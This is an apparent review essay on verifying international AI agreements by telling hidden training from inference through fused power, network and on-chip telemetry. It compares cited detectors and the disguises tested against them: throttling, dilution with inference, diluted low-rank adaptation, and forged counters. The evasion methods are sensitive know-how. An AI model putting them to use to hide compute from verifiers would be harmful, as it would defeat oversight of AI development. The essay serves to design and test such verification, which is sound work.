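# Does combining power, network and on-chip signals make AI training harder to disguise?

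## What the three channels record, and the claim that a cheater must defeat them all

AI verification means checking whether the parties to a rule about artificial intelligence are following it. Many proposed rules distinguish between training and inference, which use the same hardware. Training builds a model, or alters an existing one, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. An agreement to hold back more powerful systems could limit large training runs but let inference continue, since switching the chips off would also stop services that people depend on.

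Such an agreement needs a way for an outside party, the verifier, to tell training from inference on chips run by someone else, the operator. The operator chooses the software and schedules the jobs, and may want to hide training among permitted work. Reading the operator's code would settle most questions, but code and weights are among the most sensitive things a developer or government owns. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore look for methods that don't require access to either. The basic difficulty, they write, is that training and inference consist of the same simple arithmetic.

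That leaves the side effects of running the chips, which draw electricity, exchange data with one another, and record readings such as their utilisation, memory use, clock speed and temperature (on-chip telemetry). Each source of measurements is called a channel, and combining several channels to reach one verdict is called fusion. Fusion is attractive because an operator who manages to disguise training in the power signal must still disguise the same run in the network traffic and the chip's counters.

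### What happens in a training step and in a request

A training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The cycle starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, they work through the model in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as only running the model on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint that an operator can spread out in time but not remove. Power and utilisation stay high through both passes. Memory use exceeds what the model alone would need, because the backward pass relies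 on intermediate results from the forward pass. Traffic between chips is modest in the simplest arrangement and heavier when the run spreads the model's weights over many chips, because the chips must then keep fetching weights from one another.

Next the chips exchange gradients. A large run divides each batch among many chips, each chip computes a gradient from its own share, and all must combine their results before any can go on. During the exchange, network traffic surges, much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle, and power drops. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) borrows a model of this cycle from research on the stability of electricity grids. In that model, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each step, and power falls to about 70 per cent of its peak for the rest. For fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model,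 power falls to about 20 per cent of peak. The chip's own power reading falls too, but its utilisation counter may not, because it registers whether any program is running on the chip, and the exchange is a program.

The training step ends with the optimiser update, when the chips use the combined gradient to change the weights. Inference has no equivalent. The update is short, moves a lot of data through memory for little arithmetic, and usually adds little network traffic. It leaves its most lasting trace in the memory counter, because most optimisers store extra numbers for every weight throughout the run. A sensor that records for only a few seconds may miss the update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the supply current of a single processor in five-second windows. Every training recording contains at least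 one complete update, so the dataset has no example of a training window that falls between updates.

Because every chip waits for the slowest, activity across the whole cluster rises and falls together, roughly once a second. This rhythm, the run's cadence, varies. Overheating processors and congested links can slow a run by tens of per cent for seconds to hours, as Kimpson and colleagues' model allows, and temperature changes over the day shift throughput by another 1 to 2 per cent.

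A request to a language model has two phases. During prompt processing, the chips process the whole input at once in a brief burst of dense arithmetic, with high power draw and utilisation. Token generation then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip fetches the weights and a stored record of the text so far but does little arithmetic, so memory speed limits the rate of generation and power draw settles at a lower level. Memory use changes little once the model is loaded and its working space is allocated.

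Neither phase of inference produces gradients, but a model too large for one chip still generates traffic between chips with every token. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists high interconnect volume as a mark of both distributed inference and distributed training. The two differ more in the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. Prompts and answers contain little text, while a full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights.

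A busy service also has no regular rhythm, because requests arrive at random times and the serving software regroups them at every step. If a facility runs M independent copies of a model, their power fluctuations partly cancel, so the total fluctuation grows only as the square root of M, while total power grows as M. A hundred copies draw a hundred times as much power as one copy but fluctuate only about ten times as much. The chips in a synchronous training run raise and lower their power draw together, so the total fluctuation grows in proportion to the number of chips.

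Prompt processing, which is essentially a forward pass, weakens this contrast. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on one type of Nvidia processor, and 101 of them had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a detector hardened against disguises flagged every window of declared prompt processing as training.

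### Where the sensors sit and who controls them

| Sensor | Position | Readings | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Inside the processor, reached through the operator's software | 1 per second | Forge the values, unless special hardware protects them |
| Network tap | On links between racks, servers or single chips | All messages or a random sample | Encrypt the traffic or route it around the tap |
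| Rack or facility power meter | On the input cable | About 10 per second | Change anything behind the meter |
| Board current probe | Around the supply cables of one processor | 10 million per second | Interfere inside the server, unless the verifier secures it |

Three of these four sensors measure power, but they record largely different parts of the signal. A counter that reports once a second can represent only rhythms slower than one beat every two seconds. Most training cadences are faster than that, and Kimpson and colleagues show that a cadence of 0.9 beats per second, sampled once a second, appears as a false rhythm of 0.1. The counters do record levels and slow trends well, such as how much memory the job holds, how much energy it has used, and whether power and memory move together. A facility meter reading ten times a second captures the cadence but blurs finer detail. The board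 probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to variations faster than 34 per second, so it picks up the fine detail of the computation but does not directly register the average power level or the once-a-second swing. A good result with one of these sensors is therefore weak evidence that the others would work.

Fine-grained power measurement is also hard to install. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that measuring individual chips precisely may require changing server designs and adding a device for each of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues expect real agreements to rely instead on meters at the rack or the facility, which are about a million times slower than the board probe.

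The counters have the opposite problem. They are already on every recent Nvidia processor and cost nothing to read, but the verifier has to get the readings through the operator. Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters, covering utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the host computer. They consider two kinds of cheater. A tenant who rents chips from a cloud company controls only the programs, so the company can trust the readings. An operator who owns the hardware controls the whole software stack and could return invented numbers. Their method needs three safeguards against that operator: a protected path for reading the counters, a signed channel to the verifier, and assurance that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips offer this level of protection. They estimate that replacing four million of them would cost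 $120 billion.

The verifier can own the power meter. In Kimpson and colleagues' scheme, the verifier installs it, chooses its specification and seals it against tampering. The operator still decides which jobs run, what else is in the building, and what equipment sits between the chips and the meter. Batteries or other storage large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase the signal, a case that Kimpson and colleagues' model excludes. The operator might also bring in power that the meter doesn't measure, and Baker and colleagues suggest inspections for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

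Measurements on the public grid could help with that last problem, because the power entering a branch must equal the total recorded by the meters downstream, plus losses. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses such balances to look for undeclared sites with as few as 16 chips. Customer meters that report every 15 minutes or every hour can reveal a suspicious load running day and night, but they are far too slow to record the cadence of training.

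Researchers disagree most about network taps. Kimpson and colleagues say taps require trusting hardware that the operator controls. Baker and colleagues group them with external devices that both sides can vet, although tapping every link between chips would require changes to proprietary equipment, and taps further out cover less of the traffic. A tap also can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, nonetheless makes taps the main source of evidence. They would be simple, non-programmable devices that give the verifier only a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. The operator would keep the data and provide random samples of it for audit, and the parties would watch the cabling continuously.

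Taps of this sort collect far more than the volume and timing of messages. There is little experimental evidence about what volume and timing alone can show. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier recognises the traffic patterns of training on the fast links between processors, but none of their nine counters measures those links. The classifier could recognise these patterns only indirectly, through their effect on power, utilisation or the slower link to the host.

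### The hope, and the doubt about it

Rahman and Tajdari state the hope most directly. They write that if a verifier monitors the device, the cluster and the facility, "an adversary must evade all layers simultaneously", and that each layer adds to the difficulty of evasion. If they are right, their results with counters alone are a lower bound on what a layered monitor could achieve.

They have one measurement that gives this claim some support. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop workstation and compared the graphics processor's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary machine learning and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Under four of their disguises it drew 180 to 230 watts, because those disguises kept the host's main processor busy, which the graphics processor's counters do not register. So a disguise aimed at one channel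 showed up in another. But none of these disguises was meant to fool the plug. An adaptive evader, one who knows the detector and designs the disguise against it, would have had a reason to keep the load on the main processor low.

Rahman and Tajdari cite O'Gara and colleagues for the claim about simultaneous evasion, but O'Gara and colleagues make a narrower argument. They recommend defence in depth against physical tampering, because an attacker is less likely to get past all of several protective features around a chip. They also point out that metering several quantities at once gives redundant readings, which lowers the risk from a corrupted meter. They list changing the workload itself as a separate kind of attack, in which every sensor can still give a correct reading. Layers that protect well against forged readings may therefore do much less against disguised training.

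The same caution applies to Baker and colleagues, who propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three correspond roughly to the channels here (features on the chip, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services). Each layer is meant to verify compliance alone, but with much richer evidence than a training detector uses, including logs of what the chips ran and partial re-execution of declared work on trusted machines. They list telling training from inference by measurements such as power draw only as a supplementary method, because they consider it too coarse to complete any of their verification goals. They do sketch something close to fusion, in which the verifier compares patterns of power and bandwidth over time with those expected from the declared work. They consider it an open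 problem whether an operator could do other work while producing the same pattern.

Cankaya adds that a violator who must stay secret has to get past every layer at once on every attempt, while the verifier needs to catch only one attempt. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the violator's loss from exposure exceeds the gain. This favors the verifier over a training run lasting months, provided that each attempt is a separate chance to fail, but a disguise that works for a structural reason may keep working every day.

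Scher and Thiergart are much less hopeful. They consider verifiers who use all three channels, measuring power draw, traffic within and between servers, and the utilisation of the chip's cores. They judge that many methods of this type "appear easily spoofable", for instance by running training 20 per cent slower so that it resembles inference. They assume the cheater is a well-funded, patient state. Their 20 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and they wrote in November 2024, before the 2026 experiments produced any figures.

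Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in two other arrangements. One gives inspectors temporary access to the code while they record the power signature of approved work, so that they can compare later readings with a known baseline. The other physically limits bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough for text but too little for gradients. Unlike fusion, which is only a way to monitor the operator's activity, this limit restricts what the operator can do.

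### Four premises

The dispute is hard to settle as long as the hope stays in one piece. It contains four separate claims:

1. Each channel carries evidence of training, even after the operator has tried to remove it.
2. The channels do not fail together.
3. Hiding in one channel disturbs another, by enough for the verifier to notice.
4. The costs of hiding add up.

The extra arithmetic of the backward pass, the exchange of gradients and the optimiser update all support the claim that training leaves evidence. But a channel may record something that only accompanies training. The method of Kimpson and colleagues detects a periodic schedule, and other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it. Network evidence depends on where the taps are and how the run is organised. In one established form of distributed training, which Parshall describes, separate groups of chips run several steps before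 exchanging updates, so a tap between the groups records much less traffic.

It is harder to tell whether the channels fail together, because they all record the same process. When chips exchange gradients, the facility's power draw drops, network traffic surges and the chip's own power reading dips. An operator who changes the schedule of these exchanges changes all three signals. That could produce a shared miss, in which several channels overlook a disguised job for the same reason. If the channels miss different disguises, combining them helps even when hiding in one doesn't affect the others.

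Where the channels tend to miss the same disguised training runs, the verifier depends more on the disturbance. The workstation experiment shows that a disturbance can occur, but it may be hard to notice because permitted inference also varies with the model, the length of the prompts and the number of users. An extra hundred watts stands out on a lightly used desktop. In a data centre, the disturbance has to exceed the ordinary variation of everything the operator may legitimately run, or the verifier will also accuse honest operators.

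How much of Scher and Thiergart's doubt remains depends on how much the disguise slows training. Suppose that hiding from any one channel cuts training speed by 20 per cent. If a single slower schedule hides the training from all three channels, a 100-day run takes 125 days. If each channel needs its own disguise and the slowdowns compound, the run keeps only 51 per cent of its speed and takes about 195 days.

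## How well one channel alone detects disguised training

Combining channels is worthwhile only if it catches disguised training that the best single channel misses. Two experiments from 2026 give the clearest evidence of what one channel can catch. Rahman and Tajdari tested the chip's own counters, while Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a fast current probe. Each pair built a detector and then tried to fool it. There seems to be no comparable test for network traffic.

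Describing a detector's performance takes two rates. The detection rate is the share of training windows or runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows or runs it flags. Accuracy, the share of all windows or runs it classifies correctly, combines the two and depends on which workloads the researchers included.

### Nine counters, five rounds of disguises

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia processor, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or scientific simulation. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, including averages, the spread of the readings, and how strongly a signal repeats after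 a few seconds. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified each window.

The version intended for deployment works in two stages. The first checks whether the chip is doing AI work, and the second checks whether that work is training or inference. The second stage uses the shape and rhythm of the power, memory and clock speed readings, not their absolute levels, so an operator can't disguise training simply by matching the levels of a typical inference chip.

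The detector reliably recognised undisguised training when its own training data covered a variety of hardware. With data from all nine processor models, it made no mistakes on new runs of ordinary workloads. When the researchers left one processor model out of the data, accuracy on that model still exceeded 99 per cent. But a detector trained on data from a single consumer chip was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips.

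In each of five rounds, the researchers designed disguises to evade the current detector, then retrained it on recordings of those disguises and sometimes gave it new features.

| Round and kind of disguise | Detection rate when the disguise first appeared | Detection rate when held out after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
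| 3. Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined disguises on one processor | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Disguises across several processors | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5. Disguises built with knowledge of the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last column comes from a held-out test. The researchers grouped the disguises into 20 families. For each family, they trained the detector on ordinary workloads and the other 19 families, then tested it on the family left out. This simulates an operator inventing a disguise that the verifier has never recorded. Leaving the family out matters because the detector never missed a family once it had trained on other recordings of it.

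The paper's headline accuracy of 98.2 per cent comes from the whole corpus rather than that test, so the detector had usually learned from other runs of the same disguise. At that setting it flagged 98.9 per cent of training windows and 3.06 per cent of permitted ones. In the held-out test, the average detection rate was 95.2 per cent over 18 families and 92.2 per cent once the two families from round five were included. Gargiulo and Kulp later cite 98.2 per cent as the held-out average, which overstates how well the counters detected new disguises.

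Even the correct average overstates how well disguised training would be detected, because an operator can choose the disguise that works best. Excluding round five, the weakest result was 59.1 per cent, for training that kept the chip's utilisation low. This disguise was one of the simplest in the study and resembles the slowed-down training that Scher and Thiergart had in mind when they called such detection methods easy to spoof.

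Another weakness of the held-out test is that Rahman and Tajdari chose some of the detector's features because they had seen the disguises. After round three, they added features for cumulative energy and for the way power and memory move together. After round five, they added features for how memory fills up at the start of a job. Leaving a family's recordings out of the training data doesn't remove what the designers had learned from that family. The detection rates at each disguise's first appearance avoid this problem, and they are much lower. Training passed off as inference got past the detector about half the time when it first appeared, even though the detector had already been retrained twice.

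The lowest held-out detection rate, 42.6 per cent, was for diluted low-rank adaptation. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The operator dilutes it by mixing it with a great deal of genuine inference, so little of the training pattern is left in the counters. The evader in this round also knew how the detector worked. Such disguises evaded the round-four detector up to 94 per cent of the time.

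Rahman and Tajdari describe round five as a disaster scenario, equivalent to an operator stealing the classifier from the regulator, but it may be closer to the normal case. They have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, and a state that accepts monitoring would probably insist on examining the software used to monitor it. A verifier who depends on secrecy would have to keep the detector hidden from the people being monitored for as long as the agreement lasts.

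Their most encouraging result is that, in the held-out test, the detector caught disguises spread over several processors at least 99.6 per cent of the time. They conclude that training on many processors is harder to hide, and that this case matters for large models. That is plausible, but the comparison with 42.6 per cent mixes the effect of using more processors with the effect of what the evader knew, because none of the multi-processor disguises came from the round in which the evader knew the detector's internals. The experiments also stopped at eight processors in one machine, while a large training run uses thousands spread over many machines.

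At a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, a chip doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 alarms a day, because a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. A verifier would therefore have to judge chips by how often they trigger the detector over a longer period. This could also help against the hardest disguise, because a chip flagged in 43 per cent of windows stands out from one flagged in 3 per cent. But if false alarms cluster in a few kinds of permitted work, an honest chip running that work all day may be flagged as often as a disguised one. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings can't settle whether this happens, because they don't include services that handle many users at once, which is what most inference chips run.

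Another way to prepare for unknown disguises is to teach a detector only what training looks like and measure how far a new signal lies from that reference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (ICML 2026) applies this method to a single processor's power readings. The detector learned from training runs of Llama language models and placed training runs of Qwen, another language model family, close to the reference. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, lay further away. BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary.

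The study reports no detection rates and tests no disguised training. Its method is better suited to helping a developer prove that a declared training run took place than to finding hidden runs. To avoid detection, a hidden run only has to look unlike ordinary training, and BERT nearly did so without any attempt at disguise.

### A faster sensor and one short event

Gargiulo and Kulp replaced nine slow readings with a single fast one, from the current probe on one H200, a data-centre processor. Their 930 genuine recordings, each five seconds long, cover 25 non-AI tasks and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times running inference and ten times running each of three forms of training. Another 680 recordings cover four disguises on the same 17 models.

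For language models new to it, their detector classified the genuine recordings as training, inference or other work with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training". Like the detector in the counter study, it uses a two-stage random forest. Its 30 features exclude signal strength and mainly describe how the variation in current is distributed across low and high frequencies.

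Most of the useful information was below 20,000 cycles per second. When the researchers cut the data from about ten million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only to 95 per cent. A cheaper sensor might therefore be enough, but it would still have to be thousands of times faster than the facility meters that Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for.

The table below gives 95 per cent intervals for their average detection rates over the 17 models. They measured the slowdown on four of the models, relative to ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

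| Disguise | Detector trained on no disguises | Detector trained on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

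These are large slowdowns. A job that would take 100 days takes 139 at the low end and 326 at the high end. The figures for diluted low-rank adaptation understate the slowdown because they are measured against full fine-tuning, which is much slower than undisguised low-rank adaptation. But all the dilution figures may also overstate the loss, because they treat the added inference as waste, and an operator with real requests to serve would have had to run some of it anyway.

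As with the counters, diluted low-rank adaptation was the hardest disguise to catch. The optimiser update takes up only about 1 per cent of a five-second recording, or some 50 milliseconds, so it hardly changes the detector's features, which are averaged over the whole recording.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the update itself. During an update, the fluctuations in the chip's current become weaker and slower. The rule takes the strength of the fluctuating current, finds the quietest stretch of 20 milliseconds, and compares it with the median for the recording:

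dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

Forward and backward passes are fairly even, so their dip depth is near zero. Recordings of diluted low-rank adaptation typically reach about 0.68. The rule changes the detector's label from inference to training when the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal's power within it lies below 10 kHz. The frequency condition is meant to exclude moments when the chip is idle.

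With the rule in place, the hardened detector caught 98 to 100 per cent of the recordings it had previously found least reliably. The detector trained without any disguised examples improved even more, from 30–74 per cent to 90–100 per cent. Adding the rule helped more than training on three other disguises had.

Supporters of fusion expect this kind of improvement from a second channel, but here it came from a better-chosen feature in the same channel. A fair test of fusion therefore has to start from the strongest detector that one channel allows. Suppose researchers had added network data to the probe before anyone thought of the rule, and detection of diluted low-rank adaptation had risen from 70 to 95 per cent. They would have credited the network data with a gain that was available from the current alone. Not every sensor allows the same improvement, though. A counter that reports once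 a second will generally fail to resolve an event lasting 50 milliseconds, however well the verifier analyses the readings.

The rule has had an easy test so far. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote it after studying the disguise, and they did not test it against a disguise designed to evade it. They set its threshold at the lowest value that produced no extra false alarms on their genuine recordings, so the absence of extra false alarms on those recordings is a result of the tuning. When they tuned the rule on part of the data and tested it on the rest, it produced some extra false alarms. Every training recording also contains a complete update, so there was always something for the rule to detect.

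The permitted work in their recordings is also narrow, consisting only of inference that processes prompts in a continuous loop. This makes the test harder in one respect, because prompt processing is the part of inference most like training. But a live service also generates tokens and waits between requests, and either might produce dips of its own, so the false-alarm rate on such a service is still unknown.

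The probe's 48 to 88 per cent is only loosely comparable with the counters' 42.6 per cent. The evader in the counter study knew the detector's internals, while the one in Gargiulo and Kulp's probe study did not. The two studies also diluted the training differently and used different hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster sensor makes evasion substantially harder. The rule is stronger evidence for a fast sensor than the comparison between the two figures, because it depends on detail that the slow counters don't record.

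### Network traffic

Network traffic should be especially revealing in large runs, because inference has no gradients to exchange. But most of the evidence comes from engineers who were describing the traffic of cooperative systems and had no reason to test whether someone could disguise it.

The chips in a large job communicate mainly through collective operations, which involve a whole group of chips. *NIXT* (2026) presents a tool for monitoring these operations and applies it to the training of a 340-billion-parameter language model on 2,048 chips. Two operations accounted for nearly all the bytes. ReduceScatter, in which the chips add up their numbers and each keeps part of the total, made up 58.5 per cent. AllGather, in which every chip collects the parts held by the others, made up 41.2 per cent.

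About 70 per cent of the bytes in that run passed through network cards, and the rest stayed on the fast links between neighbouring processors. Taps between servers, which Baker and colleagues consider easier to install, would therefore have covered most of the traffic. But they would have recorded almost nothing of the gradient exchange in Rahman and Tajdari's disguised runs, because each run fitted inside one machine.

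Training and inference produce different mixes of messages. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training as many simultaneous data flows of medium to large size, and inference as small to medium messages that have to arrive quickly. One common inference operation moves only a few megabytes at a time. *NUNA* (2026), a study of network delays inside multi-processor systems, finds that inference uses small messages because it produces one token at a time, but that training often includes them too. A verifier would therefore have to look at the whole distribution of message sizes, or at volume and timing. Neither paper tries to classify workloads. Scher and Thiergart list network traffic among the signals a verifier could use, but call the differences between training and inference in such high-level measurements "speculative".

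Some tap designs would not record this traffic at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures everything entering and leaving a data centre. It would record prompts and answers but not the gradients that chips exchange inside the building. The paper mentions internal taps only as a possible further layer. Evidence from a device at the boundary is therefore little help in judging whether a tap deeper in the network could recognise training.

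*Application identification in data centres* (Popeanga, 2025), a University of Cambridge technical report, describes an experiment in recognising programs from their network traffic. Popeanga found no earlier research devoted to classifying applications from traffic inside data centres. The experiment ran three programs on a rack of servers: a cache, a web application, and a system that ranks items for a feed. Special hardware recorded the packets, and software computed 203 features for each connection. All three conventional classifiers, including a very simple one, identified the programs with 100 per cent accuracy.

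That result is less impressive than it sounds, as Popeanga acknowledges. The programs behave so differently that a single feature, such as the typical time between packets, largely separates them, and Popeanga asks whether machine learning was needed. None of the programs trains or runs a large AI model, and none is disguised as another.

In another experiment from the same report, more relevant to a verifier, a neural network distinguished runs of the feed-ranking program at different levels of performance with 95 per cent accuracy, so traffic can reveal more than which program is running. The result also means that one program's traffic changes noticeably with demand, and a detector must learn not to mistake a busy hour for a new workload. The neural network used the first 800 bytes of each connection, including its contents, and encryption would hide much of that from a tap.

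*NVBleed* (2025) comes closer to AI workloads. It studies how one program can spy on another when both share NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between processors. The spying program timed its own transfers, which slow down when another program uses the link, and could also read traffic counters. It had to recognise 18 workloads, eight of them molecular simulations and ten of them small training jobs.

The researchers scored the classifier with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when it names the wrong workload or misses the right one. Adding the counters to the timing raised the best score from 82 to 91 on a machine with eight processors, but lowered it from 89.2 to 88.6 on a machine with four. The second measurement usually helped, but not always. Both measurements came from the same link, however, and the study included no inference workloads or disguises. It shows that small training jobs leave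 recognisable patterns on the link, but it did not test whether those patterns distinguish training from inference.

The network channel still has no measured detection rate against disguised training, unlike the other two channels. Rahman and Tajdari credit their success against disguises on several processors partly to AllGather and ReduceScatter traffic on NVLink. But their traffic counters cover only PCIe, the slower link to the host, and they list NVLink throughput as a signal that a future monitor could add. Their success on eight-processor machines is therefore a result for on-chip telemetry.

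### Measurements that do not rely on the chip's counters

The results for the counters hold only if the readings are genuine. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ask what a verifier could still learn if the operator controlled both the processor and its host computer. They propose sending the processor puzzles and timing its replies, because a processor busy with something else replies late.

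Researchers have tested three puzzles that measure how busy the chip is. The first is a search through many possible answers, which the chip can divide among thousands of parallel threads. The second is a chain of calculations that it must do in order. The third is a set of large matrix multiplications, which use the same specialised units as AI models. On a T4, an older and smaller processor, the search took longer when a language model was running alongside it, and the delay grew with the size of the model.

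In the fourth test, the verifier fills part of the processor's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress, and at unpredictable moments requests a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the calculation slows down. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, a data-centre chip, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that part of the block no longer fitted, and the delay revealed this.

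These tests show that a processor is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran their puzzles alongside inference, which was enough to delay the replies, but did not compare inference with training. They also set no thresholds and report no detection or false-alarm rates. For now, the puzzles are best suited to checking chips that the operator has declared idle, where any sustained load would be suspicious.

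The three computing puzzles raise power consumption and slow down legitimate work if the verifier repeats them continuously. The memory test uses almost no extra power, but it occupies most of the chip's memory.

That drawback could be useful in some agreements, because an operator who must keep a large block of random data in place has less room for the extra numbers that training stores. The test would then restrict training directly, as a limit on bandwidth between groups of chips would. It would also prevent the chip from serving large models, so the verifier could impose it only where the permitted work is small.

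## What combining channels can gain, and what independence has to mean

A verifier that collects readings from several channels has to combine them into one verdict. The method affects how much disguised training it catches and how often it accuses an honest operator. Biometric systems, which automatically recognize people by their faces, irises or other traits, have the same problem. *Fusion of Face and Iris Biometrics* lists five levels at which a system can combine its sources, starting with the raw signals. Four methods cover most of what a verifier of AI chips might do.

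The verifier can feed the measurements from every channel to a single classifier (joint classification), or give each channel its own classifier and average the scores. It can also get a separate yes-or-no decision from each channel and raise an alarm if any channel flags training (the any-channel rule) or only if all of them do (the all-channel rule).

A cheater must defeat every channel at once under the any-channel rule, but only one channel under the all-channel rule. With averaging, a good enough disguise in one channel can cancel out a clear signal in another. Joint classification can detect relations between channels, such as whether power drops when network traffic surges, but only if its training data contain them.

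### The price of extra channels

Suppose each of three channels independently flags 1 per cent of permitted windows. Under the any-channel rule, a permitted window causes no alarm only if all three channels pass it. This happens in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.03 per cent of cases, so the combined false-alarm rate is 2.97 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the verifier must hold each channel to about 0.33 per cent.

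The table compares the rules for three unrelated channels, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Rule | False alarms | Training missed if each channel misses 20% | Training missed if each channel misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| Any channel | 2.97% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| All three channels | 0.0001% | 48.8% | 93.6% |

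A majority vote detects less training than a single channel once each channel misses more than half of the training. Only the any-channel rule improves detection against a disguise that good.

Rahman and Tajdari's counters would raise about 88 false alarms a day on an honest chip. Adding two more channels with the same false-alarm rate would bring the total to about 256 if the channels' errors were independent, but the total could be lower because false alarms may coincide. If prompt processing resembles training in all three channels, the same honest windows trigger every alarm and the total stays near 88. Under the any-channel rule, the verifier is therefore better off when false alarms coincide and worse off when misses do.

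A verifier can cut false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability that the chip is training, so the verifier can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. Suppose a channel's scores for permitted and for disguised windows follow bell curves of equal width, and the channel detects half of the disguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.33 per cent, it detects 35 per cent. Three such channels under the any-channel rule together detect about 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one channel with the same total false-alarm rate.

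Averaging the three scores would do even better in this example, detecting 96 per cent, because weak evidence from each channel adds up while unrelated noise partly cancels. But the any-channel rule does better when a disguise removes all the evidence from two channels and leaves the third intact. If the third channel alone would detect 95 per cent, the any-channel rule still detects about 90 per cent, but averaging detects only 49 per cent, because the other two channels add noise and no evidence. An operator who knows that the verifier averages scores can choose this kind of disguise.

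Adding a poor channel can also make the combined result less accurate. John Daugman's note *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example of two identity tests, each tried on 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users. The weaker test makes 2,000 errors and the stronger one 200. Accepting anyone who passes either test produces 1,100 errors, 5.5 times as many as using the stronger test alone. Accepting only those who pass both also produces 1,100.

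The result holds when each test operates at its cross-over point, where misses and false alarms are equally common. The stronger detector then misses only 100 cases. Under the any-channel rule, the weaker detector catches 99 of them but adds 999 false alarms. It would reduce total errors only if the verifier first made it strict enough to add fewer false alarms than the number of misses it removed. A network tap of unknown quality could easily add more errors than it removes if the verifier gave it the same weight as a well-tested probe.

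Counting both errors equally is a simplification. One missed training run could matter more than a thousand false alarms. But a verifier records far more permitted windows than disguised ones, so even a false-alarm rate that seems small can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

### Combining signals when nobody is hiding

*TEXAS*, Motta's 2026 master's thesis from the Polytechnic University of Milan, gives a measured example of joint classification, applied to spying between people who share a graphics processor. Two small programs run on the same processor as the victim's job and time their own operations, which slow down when the job is using the same hardware. One program times the texture units, originally built for graphics, and the other times a route that copies data into fast memory on the chip. A neural network reduces each stream of timings to 128 numbers, joins the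 two sets, and assigns the job to a family of workloads.

The texture signal alone reached an F1 score of about 0.93 out of 1 on four families: image-recognition networks, transformers (the design behind language models), recurrent networks and cryptocurrency mining. The copying signal alone reached about 0.70. Together, the two signals reached about 0.94 on five families, the original four plus diffusion models, which generate images.

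It is unclear how much of this is due to fusion, because the single-signal tests left out diffusion models. Adding this fifth family makes the task harder, so fusion may help more than the measured gain of 0.01. However, consecutive windows share 240 of their 256 measurements, so near-copies could end up in both the training and validation sets and inflate all three scores. Motta kept recordings from separate runs for a final check, but the 0.93, 0.70 and 0.94 are validation scores.

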